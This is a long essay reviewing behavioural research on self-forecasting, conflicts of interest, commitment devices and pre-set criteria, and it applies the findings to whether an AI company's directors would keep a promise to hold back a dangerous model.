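Even a good record may not be enough. *Noisy Foresight* (Chakraborty and Kendall, 2022) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly saw themselves make the right choice but never came to count on it. Each participant was given a dollar to invest repeatedly, on slightly different terms each time. In one version, participants could cash out any part of it immediately at $1.50 per dollar. Whatever they left in had a 50% chance of paying $2.20 per dollar. If it didn't, they could choose between a poor return, which was sometimes zero, and a fallback of $1 per dollar.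 Anyone paying attention would choose the fallback, so the size of the poor return should not have affected how much they left in.

About 60 per cent of the participants made the error of investing less when the poor return was lower. When they faced the later choice, they almost always got it right, though the researchers had left out the roughly 15 per cent who repeatedly took the smaller payment. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the error was more common, at close to 90 per cent, among people who had made sensible choices in a simpler task. Participants showed almost no sign of learning after twenty rounds. In the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026), Kendall suggests planning the future choice before thinking about what to do today, but admits that this is hard in practice.

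The participants in this experiment had no audience and nobody to disappoint or obey. They also erred in an unflattering direction, since their choices best fitted a model in which people expect their later selves to slip up now and then. Overrating one's own virtue therefore can't be the only reason self-forecasts fail, and sometimes people don't think the later decision through at all.

### Using other people as a guide

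A forecaster can start from the base rate, which is how often people in the same situation have taken the action being predicted. But it is hard to get people to apply the base rate to themselves, and Mazzocco's readers failed to do so with Milgram's results.

Predicting someone else's decisions avoids this difficulty. *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2016) found that students were overconfident about how early they would hand in an assignment but significantly more accurate about their classmates. A director could therefore predict what someone like her would do and use that as her own forecast. But the forecast would be only as good as her knowledge of such people, and the Amsterdam students were badly wrong about their peers.

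Rewording the question may also help. Critcher and Dunning's results suggest that a director who asks whether a conscientious company would hold back its model will think about conscience. She is more likely to think about the pressure if she asks how many out of a hundred companies would hold back their models with a rival's product already on sale. The experiments do not establish that the second question would predict her own company's decision more accurately.

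She could also leave the forecast to outsiders. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In each market, a user had asked about their own future, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. The final prices implied that 49.4 per cent of the answers would be yes, and 45 per cent were. That 4.4-point error is far smaller than the 17 and 36 points by which the shoppers and telephone respondents overestimated themselves. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the goals were different and the traders could keep updating until the market closed.

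The traders did worse than they should have on people's personal goals. On the first day, they lowered prices in markets about outside events towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but they hardly did this for personal goals. Traders who had dealt with the person before picked the winning side no more often than strangers did. Much of the correction came late and from the person whose goal it was. That person's own trades accounted for 38 per cent of the eventual movement towards the right answer, compared with 9 per cent for the creators of markets about outside events.

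The prices were too high on average. Chen and colleagues used earlier markets to correct for this, but the correction improved later forecasts by only 1.5 per cent. The main weakness of the prices was that they poorly distinguished the people who would succeed from those who would fail. Outsiders forecasting an AI company's conduct would probably have the same problem unless they knew what the directors knew, such as whether anyone had set aside money for the safeguards.

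Expertise in human behaviour is no substitute for such knowledge. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared 640 professionals' predictions of experimental results with those of crude rules, such as assuming that attempts to change behaviour have no effect. The professionals did no better than the rules, and often worse.

### Imagining the pressure, or feeling it

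Listing obstacles is common advice, but the evidence for it is mixed. Besides the two surveys, there is a study by Poon and colleagues, who tried it with students predicting whether they would give blood. Some students rated eight specific things that might stop them, such as forgetting or being too busy. They agreed more strongly that something could prevent them from donating (5.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.7 for students who rated only a general statement), but their forecasts did not change. The researchers cite earlier work in which attention to obstacles did reduce optimism, and they note that their own participants could list only the obstacles they foresaw.

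Listing obstacles had no effect on forecasts here, yet two minutes of thinking about a job lowered them in Diekmann's experiment. Perhaps people base their forecasts on what they intend to do. Thinking about needing the job would then lower the forecast because it makes someone less keen to confront the interviewer, whereas thinking about being busy would not, because the person still wants to give blood just as much. No experiment here tests this directly. If this is right, a board should spend less time listing what could go wrong and more time imagining how badly it will want to launch.

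A rehearsal would go further by making people feel some of the pressure. The best evidence for this is that Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's participants made accurate forecasts about others when they were in the same state themselves. But the benefit lasted only as long as the state did, so an AI company that staged a mock launch by a rival would need to collect its directors' forecasts during the exercise, before they calmed down. Even then, the pressure would be weaker than in a real launch, because no customers would be leaving. Diekmann and colleagues recommend role-play for harassment training, partly so that people can practise a response, but they did not test it.

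A more accurate forecast does not make anyone behave better. The students who had seen the frightening film forecast more accurately because fewer of them said they would perform, but none of them did perform. Shelton's volunteers gave the orders themselves even though they had just studied Milgram's results.

Forecasts and behavior can also respond to different things. In one of Koehler and Poon's 2006 experiments, which Poon and colleagues describe, people estimated how likely they were to take part in an online survey for a student's project. Telling them their help was crucial, rather than useful, raised their forecasts but had relatively little effect on participation. A reminder just before the survey began had a substantial effect on participation, but it had barely affected their forecasts. People who trusted those forecasts would have seen little reason to ask for a reminder.

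## Does the error appear under competition and in professional judgement?

The people in the experiments so far faced an experimenter, an interviewer or an audience, but no rival. The AI company's directors have rivals, and they also have to judge what their own model's test result means while having a strong interest in one of the answers.

### Negotiators who expected to fight

*From Self-Prediction to Self-Defeat* (Diekmann, Tenbrunsel and Galinsky, 2003) describes four studies of how people bargain with a tough opponent. In the first, people predicted that they would negotiate more competitively against a very competitive opponent than against a less competitive one.

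The second and third studies measured behaviour in negotiations and found the opposite. People who expected a very competitive opponent set less ambitious reservation prices (the worst price they would accept before walking away), made less demanding counteroffers and ended up with worse deals. The fourth study compared forecasts with behaviour in the same sample, as the funny-story experiment did, and again found systematic errors. Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation (2023) describes the participants as MBA students who had planned to match a competitive opponent but then made concessions.

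Expecting a tough negotiation seems to have been enough to weaken people's positions. Negotiators normally set a reservation price while preparing, before the other side has demanded anything. They then asked for less, which gave the opponent the kind of result a tough bargainer gets, and the researchers call the expectation self-fulfilling. If AI companies behave the same way, a rumour that a rival is about to launch could lead them to loosen a safety limit before any launch.

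Program on Negotiation's *Great expectations?* accepts that concessions may be necessary when an opponent is tough because she has a very good alternative. But a reservation price should depend on the negotiator's own best alternative, which the opponent's manner does not change. Program on Negotiation's *Protecting Yourself from Competitive Expectations*, adapted from an article by Diekmann and Tenbrunsel, therefore advises people to ignore the opponent when setting their reservation price, and to adjust it later only if they learn something about their own alternative. This advice is sensible, but people who follow it when preparing might still give way during the negotiation.

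The negotiators expected a tough opponent to make them hold out for more, but they settled for less. A negotiator competes by refusing a poor deal, whereas a company competes by launching its product, so applying the finding directly to competition would suggest that AI companies race less than they expect to. It is more useful to compare the negotiator's limit with the company's safety threshold, which the company may also hold to less firmly than it expects.

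### How much does competition change?

It matters whether competition makes people behave less morally, because a company that releases a dangerous model may have done something wrong, unlike a negotiator who settles for a low price. A well-known experiment found that people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they competed in a market. Later experiments with different designs gave inconclusive results.

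Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited independent research teams to design online experiments, each with one version that involved competition and one that didn't. They chose 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 teams delivered working software. Huber and colleagues then randomly assigned 18,123 people to these 45 experiments, about 400 to each.

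In one experiment, people solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10p for each answer they claimed to have right. In the competitive version, anyone who claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent got another 70p. The measure of immoral behaviour was how far people inflated their scores. In another experiment, people moved sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. The competitive version added a £10 prize for whoever in a group of 25 positioned the most sliders.

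Across all 45 experiments, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). A second method of analysis gave 0.086. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour in both versions follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive version would behave worse than a random person from the other version about 52 times in 100.

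Eight of the 45 experiments found at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two found such evidence that it made behaviour better, and 35 found no clear effect. Chance explains some of this variation, but Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect also varies between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the size of the average effect. On those figures, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten.

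In 26 of the experiments, behaving badly helped a person win, as skipping safety work could help a company launch first. The effect of competition did not clearly differ between these experiments and the rest. One might expect it to do more harm in these 26, and with so few experiments the analysis could easily have missed a difference.

On this evidence, competition does not look like a general cause of serious misconduct. However, the participants were competing online with strangers for small sums. An AI company may fear losing its best customers or its next round of funding, so the pressure on it could be much stronger. Even so, blaming competition for a particular broken promise requires evidence from that case, such as what the directors were planning the week before the rival's launch. The experiments also measured only behaviour, so they do not show whether people can foresee how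 competition will affect them.

### Professionals with a stake in the answer

Before the AI company's directors decide whether to release the model, someone has to judge whether it crossed the threshold. That person may be an honest expert who also wants the answer to be no. Doctors and auditors have long been in similar positions.

*Of principles and pens* (Steinman et al., 2001) reports a survey of 105 trainee doctors at a university-based programme about gifts and promotions from drug companies. Sixty-one per cent said that promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent believed that other doctors were similarly unaffected. If the 61 per cent were right about themselves, most of the trainees were unaffected, and their low opinion of other doctors was wrong at least about their fellow trainees. The survey did not track prescriptions, so it cannot show how many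 were wrong about themselves.

It did show that disapproval had little effect on what the trainees accepted. All 13 who considered free conference lunches inappropriate had eaten them, and all 18 who objected to free pens had taken them. Still, more than two-thirds of the trainees thought it appropriate for a medical institution to have rules on dealings with the industry. People may be more willing to accept a rule that applies to everyone than to admit that they need one themselves.

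Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested professional judgement more directly. They gave auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in question had hired them as its external auditor. The others read that they were working for an investor considering investing in the company. Nine people withdrew their responses, leaving 130. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. Age and years of experience made no difference.

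The eight-point gap appeared even though no real client was involved and nobody had to justify a decision. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. However, the experiment had no neutral group, so the auditors working for the investor may have been too strict, rather than the others too lenient.

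Two laboratory experiments in the same paper did have a benchmark for the judgements. In each, 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. A panel of accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the researchers their own valuations and earned extra money if these were close to the panel's.

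In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers' pay scheme made no significant difference to these valuations. Even advisers on a fixed fee valued the company in their client's favour, though they gained nothing by doing so.

The advisers knew that their role had affected their private valuations, but they underestimated the effect. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their valuations by $0.89 million on average, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the gap of nearly $8 million between the two groups. In the second experiment, where all the advisers received a fixed fee, their estimates accounted for about a third of a $5.2 million gap. The advisers were also too confident. Fifty-seven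 per cent bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 per cent were right.

The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation. The roles may have had no real effect on what the advisers believed, and the advisers may have slanted their private figures only to match their public ones. If so, an AI company would face a slightly different problem, but no easier one. Staff who have spent months praising a model to customers might feel bound to stand by it when they interpret the danger test.

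*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for its theory of why professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A director whose judgement has shifted in this way may release the model in the sincere belief that it never crossed the threshold, and afterwards see no broken promise. This differs from the case of a director who knows what they ought to do but loses their nerve.

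Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein wrote in 1997 that existing arrangements made it psychologically impossible for auditors to stay objective. King (2002) disputed this in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*. People playing auditors showed a self-serving bias, but it disappeared when they belonged to groups that pressed them to conform to the group's goals. A testing team that prides itself on finding problems might protect its members from the bias in the same way. But its members also belong to a company that wants to launch, and the experiment does not show which loyalty would be stronger.

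### Why disclosure may not help

Professionals often deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it, which leaves others to decide how far to discount their judgement. That is difficult even when the professional is candid. If the advisers in the first laboratory experiment had told readers exactly how much they thought their role had shifted their valuations, and readers had corrected for it, the two sides' valuations would still have been nearly $7 million apart.

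Disclosure could even make the bias worse. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued this about auditors in 2002, according to a summary by the accountant James Martin, and added that investors cannot accurately allow for a disclosed conflict of interest. The bias may grow because people who have warned their audience feel freer to favour their own side, expecting the audience to protect itself. Cain suggests, in a doctoral dissertation on the shortcomings of disclosure, that the organisational setting can reduce or worsen them.

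If an AI company says in a safety report that its own employees judged the test, outsiders know to examine the report more closely. But they still can't tell whether a different team would have reached the same conclusion, and if the company keeps the test results private, they may have no way to find out.

### Acting out an AI race

A few researchers have put people in the position of AI developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people recruited online played companies racing in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player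 who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, which the two players split if they tied.

Unsafe choices increased the risk of a setback, which would wipe out the earnings of a player who won or tied. A player who chose unsafe development every time faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. In a race of average length with a 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose safe development would each earn about 59 points, while two who always chose unsafe development could each expect about 7. Players still often chose unsafe development in that version.

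The results supported neither of the two main pre-registered predictions. People did not behave significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent rather than 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In unplanned analyses, a player whose opponent had just chosen unsafe development was more likely to choose it next. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds were almost twice as high.

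The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind did choose unsafe development more often overall. But in the fullest analysis, being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices only when both players had just played safe, and this association was barely significant in one version and not significant in another. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much safer people would have been without one.

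Role-playing games are less controlled but more lifelike, and some of their players know the industry. In Intelligence Rising, teams of usually two or three people act as governments and technology companies while AI becomes more powerful. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides where to direct its AI research, and it can keep either secret from the others. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In at least ten of them, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and four games were for groups from AI companies.

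When research in the game was public, the company teams almost always began to race. They stressed to the government teams that safety was important but often gave it low priority in their own plans. Deception was common. The team playing Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research was complete, then carried on in secret. Agreements that teams drafted in a hurry near the end often collapsed.

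This closely resembles the AI company's story, but it is weak evidence that real companies would behave that way. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game and also co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also decided the outcomes of many player actions as they went along, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge could push the story in particular directions.

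The designers wanted players to come away more aware of catastrophic risks, and they built some of the racing into the rules, so that companies would pull ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Players also had only a few hours to reach their goals and could lie without losing a job or a friend, so they may have taken risks they would never take at work. Still, the games show that people who know the arguments for caution will abandon it in play, which should make a director less sure that knowing those arguments will protect her.

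### From other groups to AI staff

None of these studies asked people who build or review AI models to predict what they would do near a danger threshold and then compared the predictions with their actual decisions. A company may have done this privately. Without such a comparison, claims about how well AI staff predict their own decisions are inferences from studies of other groups.

The inference is strongest for the determination. Like the auditors, a reviewer at an AI company often has ambiguous evidence and an employer who prefers one answer, and her professional experience may not help. She is likely to believe she can set her employer's interests aside, but the advisers' private valuations suggest she will only partly succeed. This could also apply to an outside reviewer whom the company pays and can decline to rehire, although the advisers leaned towards their clients even without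 a financial reason.

The inference is weaker for the decision to launch. Negotiators and players in a race decided alone or in small teams, with little at stake, while a launch needs the agreement of many people, some of whom may object. The numbers in these studies also can't be applied to an AI company, because the eight-point gap between the auditors depends on the cases they read, and the average effect of competition combines experiments with very different results.

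AI companies could collect better evidence. Before each danger test, every reviewer could privately record how likely they would be to recommend a delay at each possible score. Someone outside the team could keep these predictions and compare them with the reviewers' actual recommendations after the test. One company makes too few of these decisions to learn much alone, so several would have to pool their records, including cases in which reviewers predicted their own recommendations wrongly.

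## Do commitment devices work for individuals?

People who doubt that they will stick to a plan can use a commitment device, such as a deposit they lose if they fail. Economists have tested these devices on savers, smokers, students and gym members. To choose a device that is strong enough, people must also predict how strong the temptation will be.

### A penalty of the wrong size

Economists usually explain the demand for commitment devices by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. In a widely used model that David Laibson set out in 1997, a person counts immediate costs and benefits in full and multiplies all later ones by a fraction, β (beta). In 1999, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin allowed for people who misjudge their own bias.

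Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort and later brings a benefit worth 14 units, and a woman's β is 0.6. A week ahead, both are in the future, so she multiplies both by 0.6. The benefit counts as 8.4 and the effort as 6, so she plans to do the task. On the day, the effort counts in full. She now weighs a benefit of 8.4 against effort of 10 and doesn't do the task, although she has learned nothing new about it.

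An immediate penalty for skipping the task would keep her to the plan if it were larger than the difference, 1.6. Whether she chooses such a penalty depends on what she believes about herself:

- A sophisticated planner knows that her β is 0.6 and picks a penalty just above 1.6.
- A naive planner thinks her β will be 1. She expects to do the task anyway and sees no need for a penalty.
- A partly naive planner knows she has a bias but underestimates it. If she thinks her β is 0.65, she expects the benefit to be worth 9.1 on the day, so a penalty just above 0.9 should be enough. She signs up for 1.0. On the day she would need more than 1.6, so she skips the task and pays.

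Although the partly naive planner's estimate of β was wrong by only 0.05, she ends up worse off than the naive planner, who also skips the task but pays nothing.

She could allow for error by choosing a much larger penalty, but John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, explains that this can be unattractive because the penalty may be due even if illness or a lost job makes the task impossible. Suppose there is an even chance of this. A week ahead, the planner sees a 50 per cent chance of gaining 4 (the benefit of 14 minus the effort of 10), worth 2 on average. A penalty of 1.6 would cost her 0.8 on average, so the device is worth having. Someone with a β of 0.3 would need a penalty of 5.8, which would cost 2.9 on average, and would be right to refuse. John's model therefore predicts that, among equally biased people who know they need help, those who underestimate their bias most will be the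 most willing to sign up.

### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines on a savings account that customers could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. They could not change the terms later, and the account paid the same interest as an ordinary one. The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but required a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official document as proof. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

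The bank offered the account to 710 customers chosen at random, and 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, a difference equal to 81 per cent of what people had saved before the experiment. Women whose answers to questions about money now or later suggested present bias were more likely to open the account, which fits the idea that some people are aware of their own present bias. The pattern among men was similar but not statistically significant.

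The average includes many accounts that had little effect. According to John, half of the customers who opened an account never made another deposit, and only six of the 62 who had chosen a target amount reached it within a year.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher device with the same bank. Its staff approached smokers in the street and offered 781 of them a six-month savings account. Those who passed a urine test for nicotine at the end got their money back, while those who failed or missed the test lost all of it to charity. Eighty-three smokers (11 per cent) signed up and deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months.

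The bank gave a surprise test after 12 months, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which 9 to 15 per cent passed. These figures are ranges mainly because the researchers used different ways of counting people who did not take the test. The effect compares well with other treatments for smoking. The paper discloses that Karlan had an interest in the result as president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online.

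Even so, 66 per cent of the smokers who signed up failed the six-month test. Before hearing about the contract, 74 per cent of those who signed up had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of those who turned it down. It seems odd that the more confident smokers were more likely to sign up, since the contract was meant for people who doubt themselves. Perhaps, like the shoppers with their home projects, they were reporting how much they wanted to succeed.

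The smokers who failed the test had all opened their accounts with the minimum deposit of 50 pesos, and they made about seven deposits on average, compared with 21 among those who passed. They may have had too little at stake to stop them smoking, or they may have stopped making deposits because they had already started smoking again. The deposits may not explain the whole benefit of the offer, because smokers who refused the contract passed the test about as often as the control group, even though many of the keenest quitters had signed up and so were not in this group.

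### The trouble with deadlines

For years, the best-known evidence on self-binding was a 2002 paper on deadlines by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, which the journal retracted on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). The paper reported that students and paid proofreaders often set themselves deadlines with penalties for lateness, that these helped somewhat, and that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else helped more.

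The retraction followed two analyses of the original data by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026). *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* shows that 18 of the 20 people with a single final deadline in the proofreading experiment matched another participant exactly in the number of corrections they made on each of the three texts. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* identifies 13 altered grades among the students who set their own deadlines. The three researchers concluded that someone had tampered with the data from both experiments. Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, found the evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. Ariely (2026) wrote on his website that neither his records nor his memory were enough to answer the questions raised.

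Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, reran the proofreading experiment with 124 people. Participants had three weeks to find the errors in three tedious texts and were fined $2 for each day they were late. About nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines did so. Neither these deadlines nor evenly spaced ones had a detectable effect on how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Fewer than half of the participants submitted all three texts, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

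Other experiments give little support to deadlines. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) found that regular deadlines did not make people more likely to complete a lengthy task. As Hyndman and Bisin describe the experiment, participants earned $95 if they logged 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60 per cent of those with only a final deadline finished, compared with about 40 per cent of those who also had to meet weekly targets.

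In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) again found that many students wanted to set their own deadlines but that deadlines did not raise completion rates. They attribute this to students putting off the work until just before the deadline and then finding it harder than they had expected. If so, students missed deadlines because of the same poor forecasting that the deadlines should have guarded against.

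### Who signs up, and who loses

John ran her own experiment with another Philippine bank and 913 people from low-income areas. Everyone drew up a plan to save for a large expense, such as school fees, and the bank offered half of them, chosen at random, an account that made the plan binding. Those who accepted set their own penalty for defaulting, which would go to charity. The bank closed the account and charged the penalty once someone fell three deposits behind, according to *When Commitment Fails*, a blog post John wrote under the name Hofmann.

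Twenty-seven per cent of those offered the account opened one. Across everyone offered one, bank savings rose by 429 pesos compared with the control group, which saved 27 pesos on average. But 55 per cent of those who opened an account defaulted, and they paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of those who defaulted did so immediately after opening the account.

Bad luck probably doesn't explain most of these defaults. If job loss or illness had interrupted people's saving, many would have stopped partway, but most either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. John also estimated how aware people were of their own bias. Among equally biased people, those who were more aware of it were less likely to open the account. When they did open one, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

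These results fit the worked example, in which the partly naive planner picks a penalty too small to keep her to her plan. However, John measured awareness indirectly, by combining signs of inconsistent choices with people's reports of feeling tempted. She also considers other explanations, including overoptimism about future income and persuasion by the bank's marketers.

John compared how often people followed through in other experiments. The table gives some of her figures, which are only roughly comparable because each experiment defined success differently. Someone who misses a target may still have gained from trying.

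| Device | Signed up | Followed through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings locked until a target amount | 28% (including accounts locked until a date) | 10% reached it within a year | Savings stay locked |
| Bets on losing weight | Only bettors studied | 20% | $143 on average |
| Deposit on quitting smoking | 11% | 34% | The deposit |
| Prepaid check-ups for high blood pressure | 14% | 34% attended at least one | The prepaid fee |
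| Savings in fixed instalments | 27% | 45% | 150–300 pesos |
| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% | $58 on average |
| Daily target for data entry | 36% | 97% | Half the day's earnings |

The data-entry workers did far better than anyone else. They chose their own cautious targets, but the researchers set a large penalty. The workers probably also knew from experience how much they could type in a day. One experiment can't show which of these things mattered, but letting people choose the target while someone else sets the penalty would at least avoid the partly naive planner's mistake.

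Some people sign up for commitment contracts that make little sense for them. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they visited a certain number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so its main attraction was that it could motivate them to go. Sixty-four per cent preferred it when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12, and 32 per cent when it was 16.

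The researchers also offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if people visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, although few people join a gym to go less. In a later summary, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. The researchers ruled out that people had confused the two contracts or stopped paying attention, and concluded that many people misjudge what such a contract is worth to them.

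The researchers also showed some members their past attendance and told them that people at the gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This lowered their forecasts and made them less likely to choose a contract to go more. From people's forecasts and visits, the researchers estimated an average β of 0.55, whereas people behaved as if they thought it was 0.84. With those values, the planner in the worked example would expect the benefit to be worth about 11.8 on the day and see no need for a penalty, but when the day came she would find it worth only 7.7.

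People randomly assigned a contract that paid $80 only for 12 or more visits went 3.5 more times than they otherwise would have. But the researchers estimate that people who chose the contracts ended up $8 to $19 worse off on average, even counting the benefits of exercise. Many missed the target and lost the money, while others put off going and then crammed in visits at the end. Paying everyone a small sum per visit would have done more good for the same increase in attendance.

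### Plans without penalties

A simpler approach is to decide in advance exactly when and how to act. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" an implementation intention. Noticing X is meant to prompt the action, so the person does not have to remember it or decide again. In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. *The When and How of Planning*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, covered 642 tests and also found benefits.

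Groups can make these plans too. In a 2015 paper, Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer studied groups deciding whether to keep investing in a failing project. Groups often put more into such projects after bad news, but this tendency was weaker in groups that had planned to judge the project as a neutral observer would. A plan like this changes how the group looks at the decision, unlike a stopping rule, which fixes the decision in advance.

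An implementation intention has the same form as an AI company's if-then commitment, but breaking it carries no penalty. It should help most when people still want to act but might forget or hesitate, much like the reminder in Koehler and Poon's survey experiment. Directors who have come to prefer releasing the model need something stronger, though a plan to reread the test results before discussing the rival might slow that change of mind.

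### From a person to a company

A company could easily make the partly naive planner's mistake. Directors who underestimate how much they will want to launch a model may think the risk to the company's reputation is enough to make them keep a safety promise. They would then release the model and accept the criticism, leaving anyone who had relied on the promise worse off than if the company had never made it.

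High take-up is weak evidence that a commitment device works, and the number of companies that have published frameworks measures only take-up. Nine in ten proofreaders chose deadlines that did not detectably improve their work, and the gym members often took contracts with opposite goals.

In the Philippines, the bank held the money and enforced the terms. Smokers could not judge their own urine tests, and savers needed a document such as a death certificate to get an exception. An AI company that can revise its own framework and judge its own tests is more like the savers who bought a locked box for small change from the same bank, because they could easily break the box open even though the bank kept the key.

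Present bias may explain less about companies, which often abandon plans for strategic reasons. Suppose a rival's launch raises the real cost of waiting in the worked example from 10 to 16. The benefit is still 14, so the company does better by releasing the model, even if it has no present bias (β = 1). A penalty above 2 would still hold it to the plan, but the directors would have little reason to volunteer for one unless it also changed what their rival did. The public may still want the penalty, because it receives much of the benefit of waiting.

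Another difference is that a smoker who fails the test loses his own money, but when a company's directors break a promise, the loss may fall on its shareholders and staff. The directors who made the promise may have left by then.

Averages across hundreds of people are also of limited use to someone depending on a single company. A health service could reasonably adopt the smoking contract because it raised the number of people who quit, even though two-thirds of those who signed it failed. But a government that relies on one AI company to hold back a dangerous model needs that particular company to keep its commitment.

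## Does fixing the criteria in advance stop evaluators from moving them?

Suppose the AI company's directors would forfeit a large deposit if they released a model past the danger threshold. They could still keep the deposit by reinterpreting the threshold after seeing the test score. People in hiring, business and science also reinterpret criteria after the fact, and the usual remedy is to settle the criteria before anyone knows the result.

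### Redefining the job

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen described the problem in a 2005 paper on what they called constructed criteria. In one experiment, people assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some read about a streetwise applicant without much formal education, and others about an educated applicant without much street experience. People changed their idea of the job so that it called for whichever strengths the man had, though they did not think he was tougher or better educated than a woman with the same record. In the last of the three experiments, the discrimination disappeared among people who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

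Evaluators can shift their criteria without lying, because there are reasonable arguments for valuing either education or knowledge of the streets in a police chief. The people who shifted their criteria also tended to think of themselves as objective, so asking a reviewer whether she is being fair is unlikely to expose the problem.

The finding now looks less secure, because the samples were small and a later, larger replication of the police-chief scenario found no overall shift in the criteria. Male evaluators in the replication favoured the woman. Attitudes may have changed in the 15 years between the studies, and people who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman, perhaps because they had guessed the purpose. The replication did not repeat the commitment step, so that part of the original paper still rests on one small experiment.

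*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) provides better evidence that fixing the criteria in advance helps. In its last experiment, people read about two studies of whether children do better at home or in day care, one using random assignment and the other statistical matching. People normally criticized the method of whichever study contradicted their existing beliefs. When they had to say, before seeing the results, which method they trusted more, those beliefs no longer affected how they judged the studies, and they changed their minds more in response to the evidence.

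Some of these people believed that home care was better but used day care for their own children, or expected to, so they presumably hoped the research would prove them wrong. A reanalysis of the data found that their judgements followed their beliefs, not their hopes. They showed no wishful thinking, so the study did not test whether committing to criteria in advance corrects it. This gap is important for the AI company, because its directors may have no firm belief about whether the model is dangerous, only a strong wish that it isn't.

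Ebersole also had people predict their scores on a hard anagram task, either before or after doing it. The predictions made beforehand were further from the actual scores, and the people who made them revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. People who predict afterwards tend to shift their predictions towards the result, so they have less error to learn from.

### When to abandon a project

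Deciding whether to drop a failing product is much like deciding whether to stop work on a dangerous model, since stopping means admitting that an expensive plan has gone wrong. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to get people to stop funding losing projects. One of the three that worked best was to set a minimum target in advance and change course if the project missed it. The others were to make failure less threatening and to judge people on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome.

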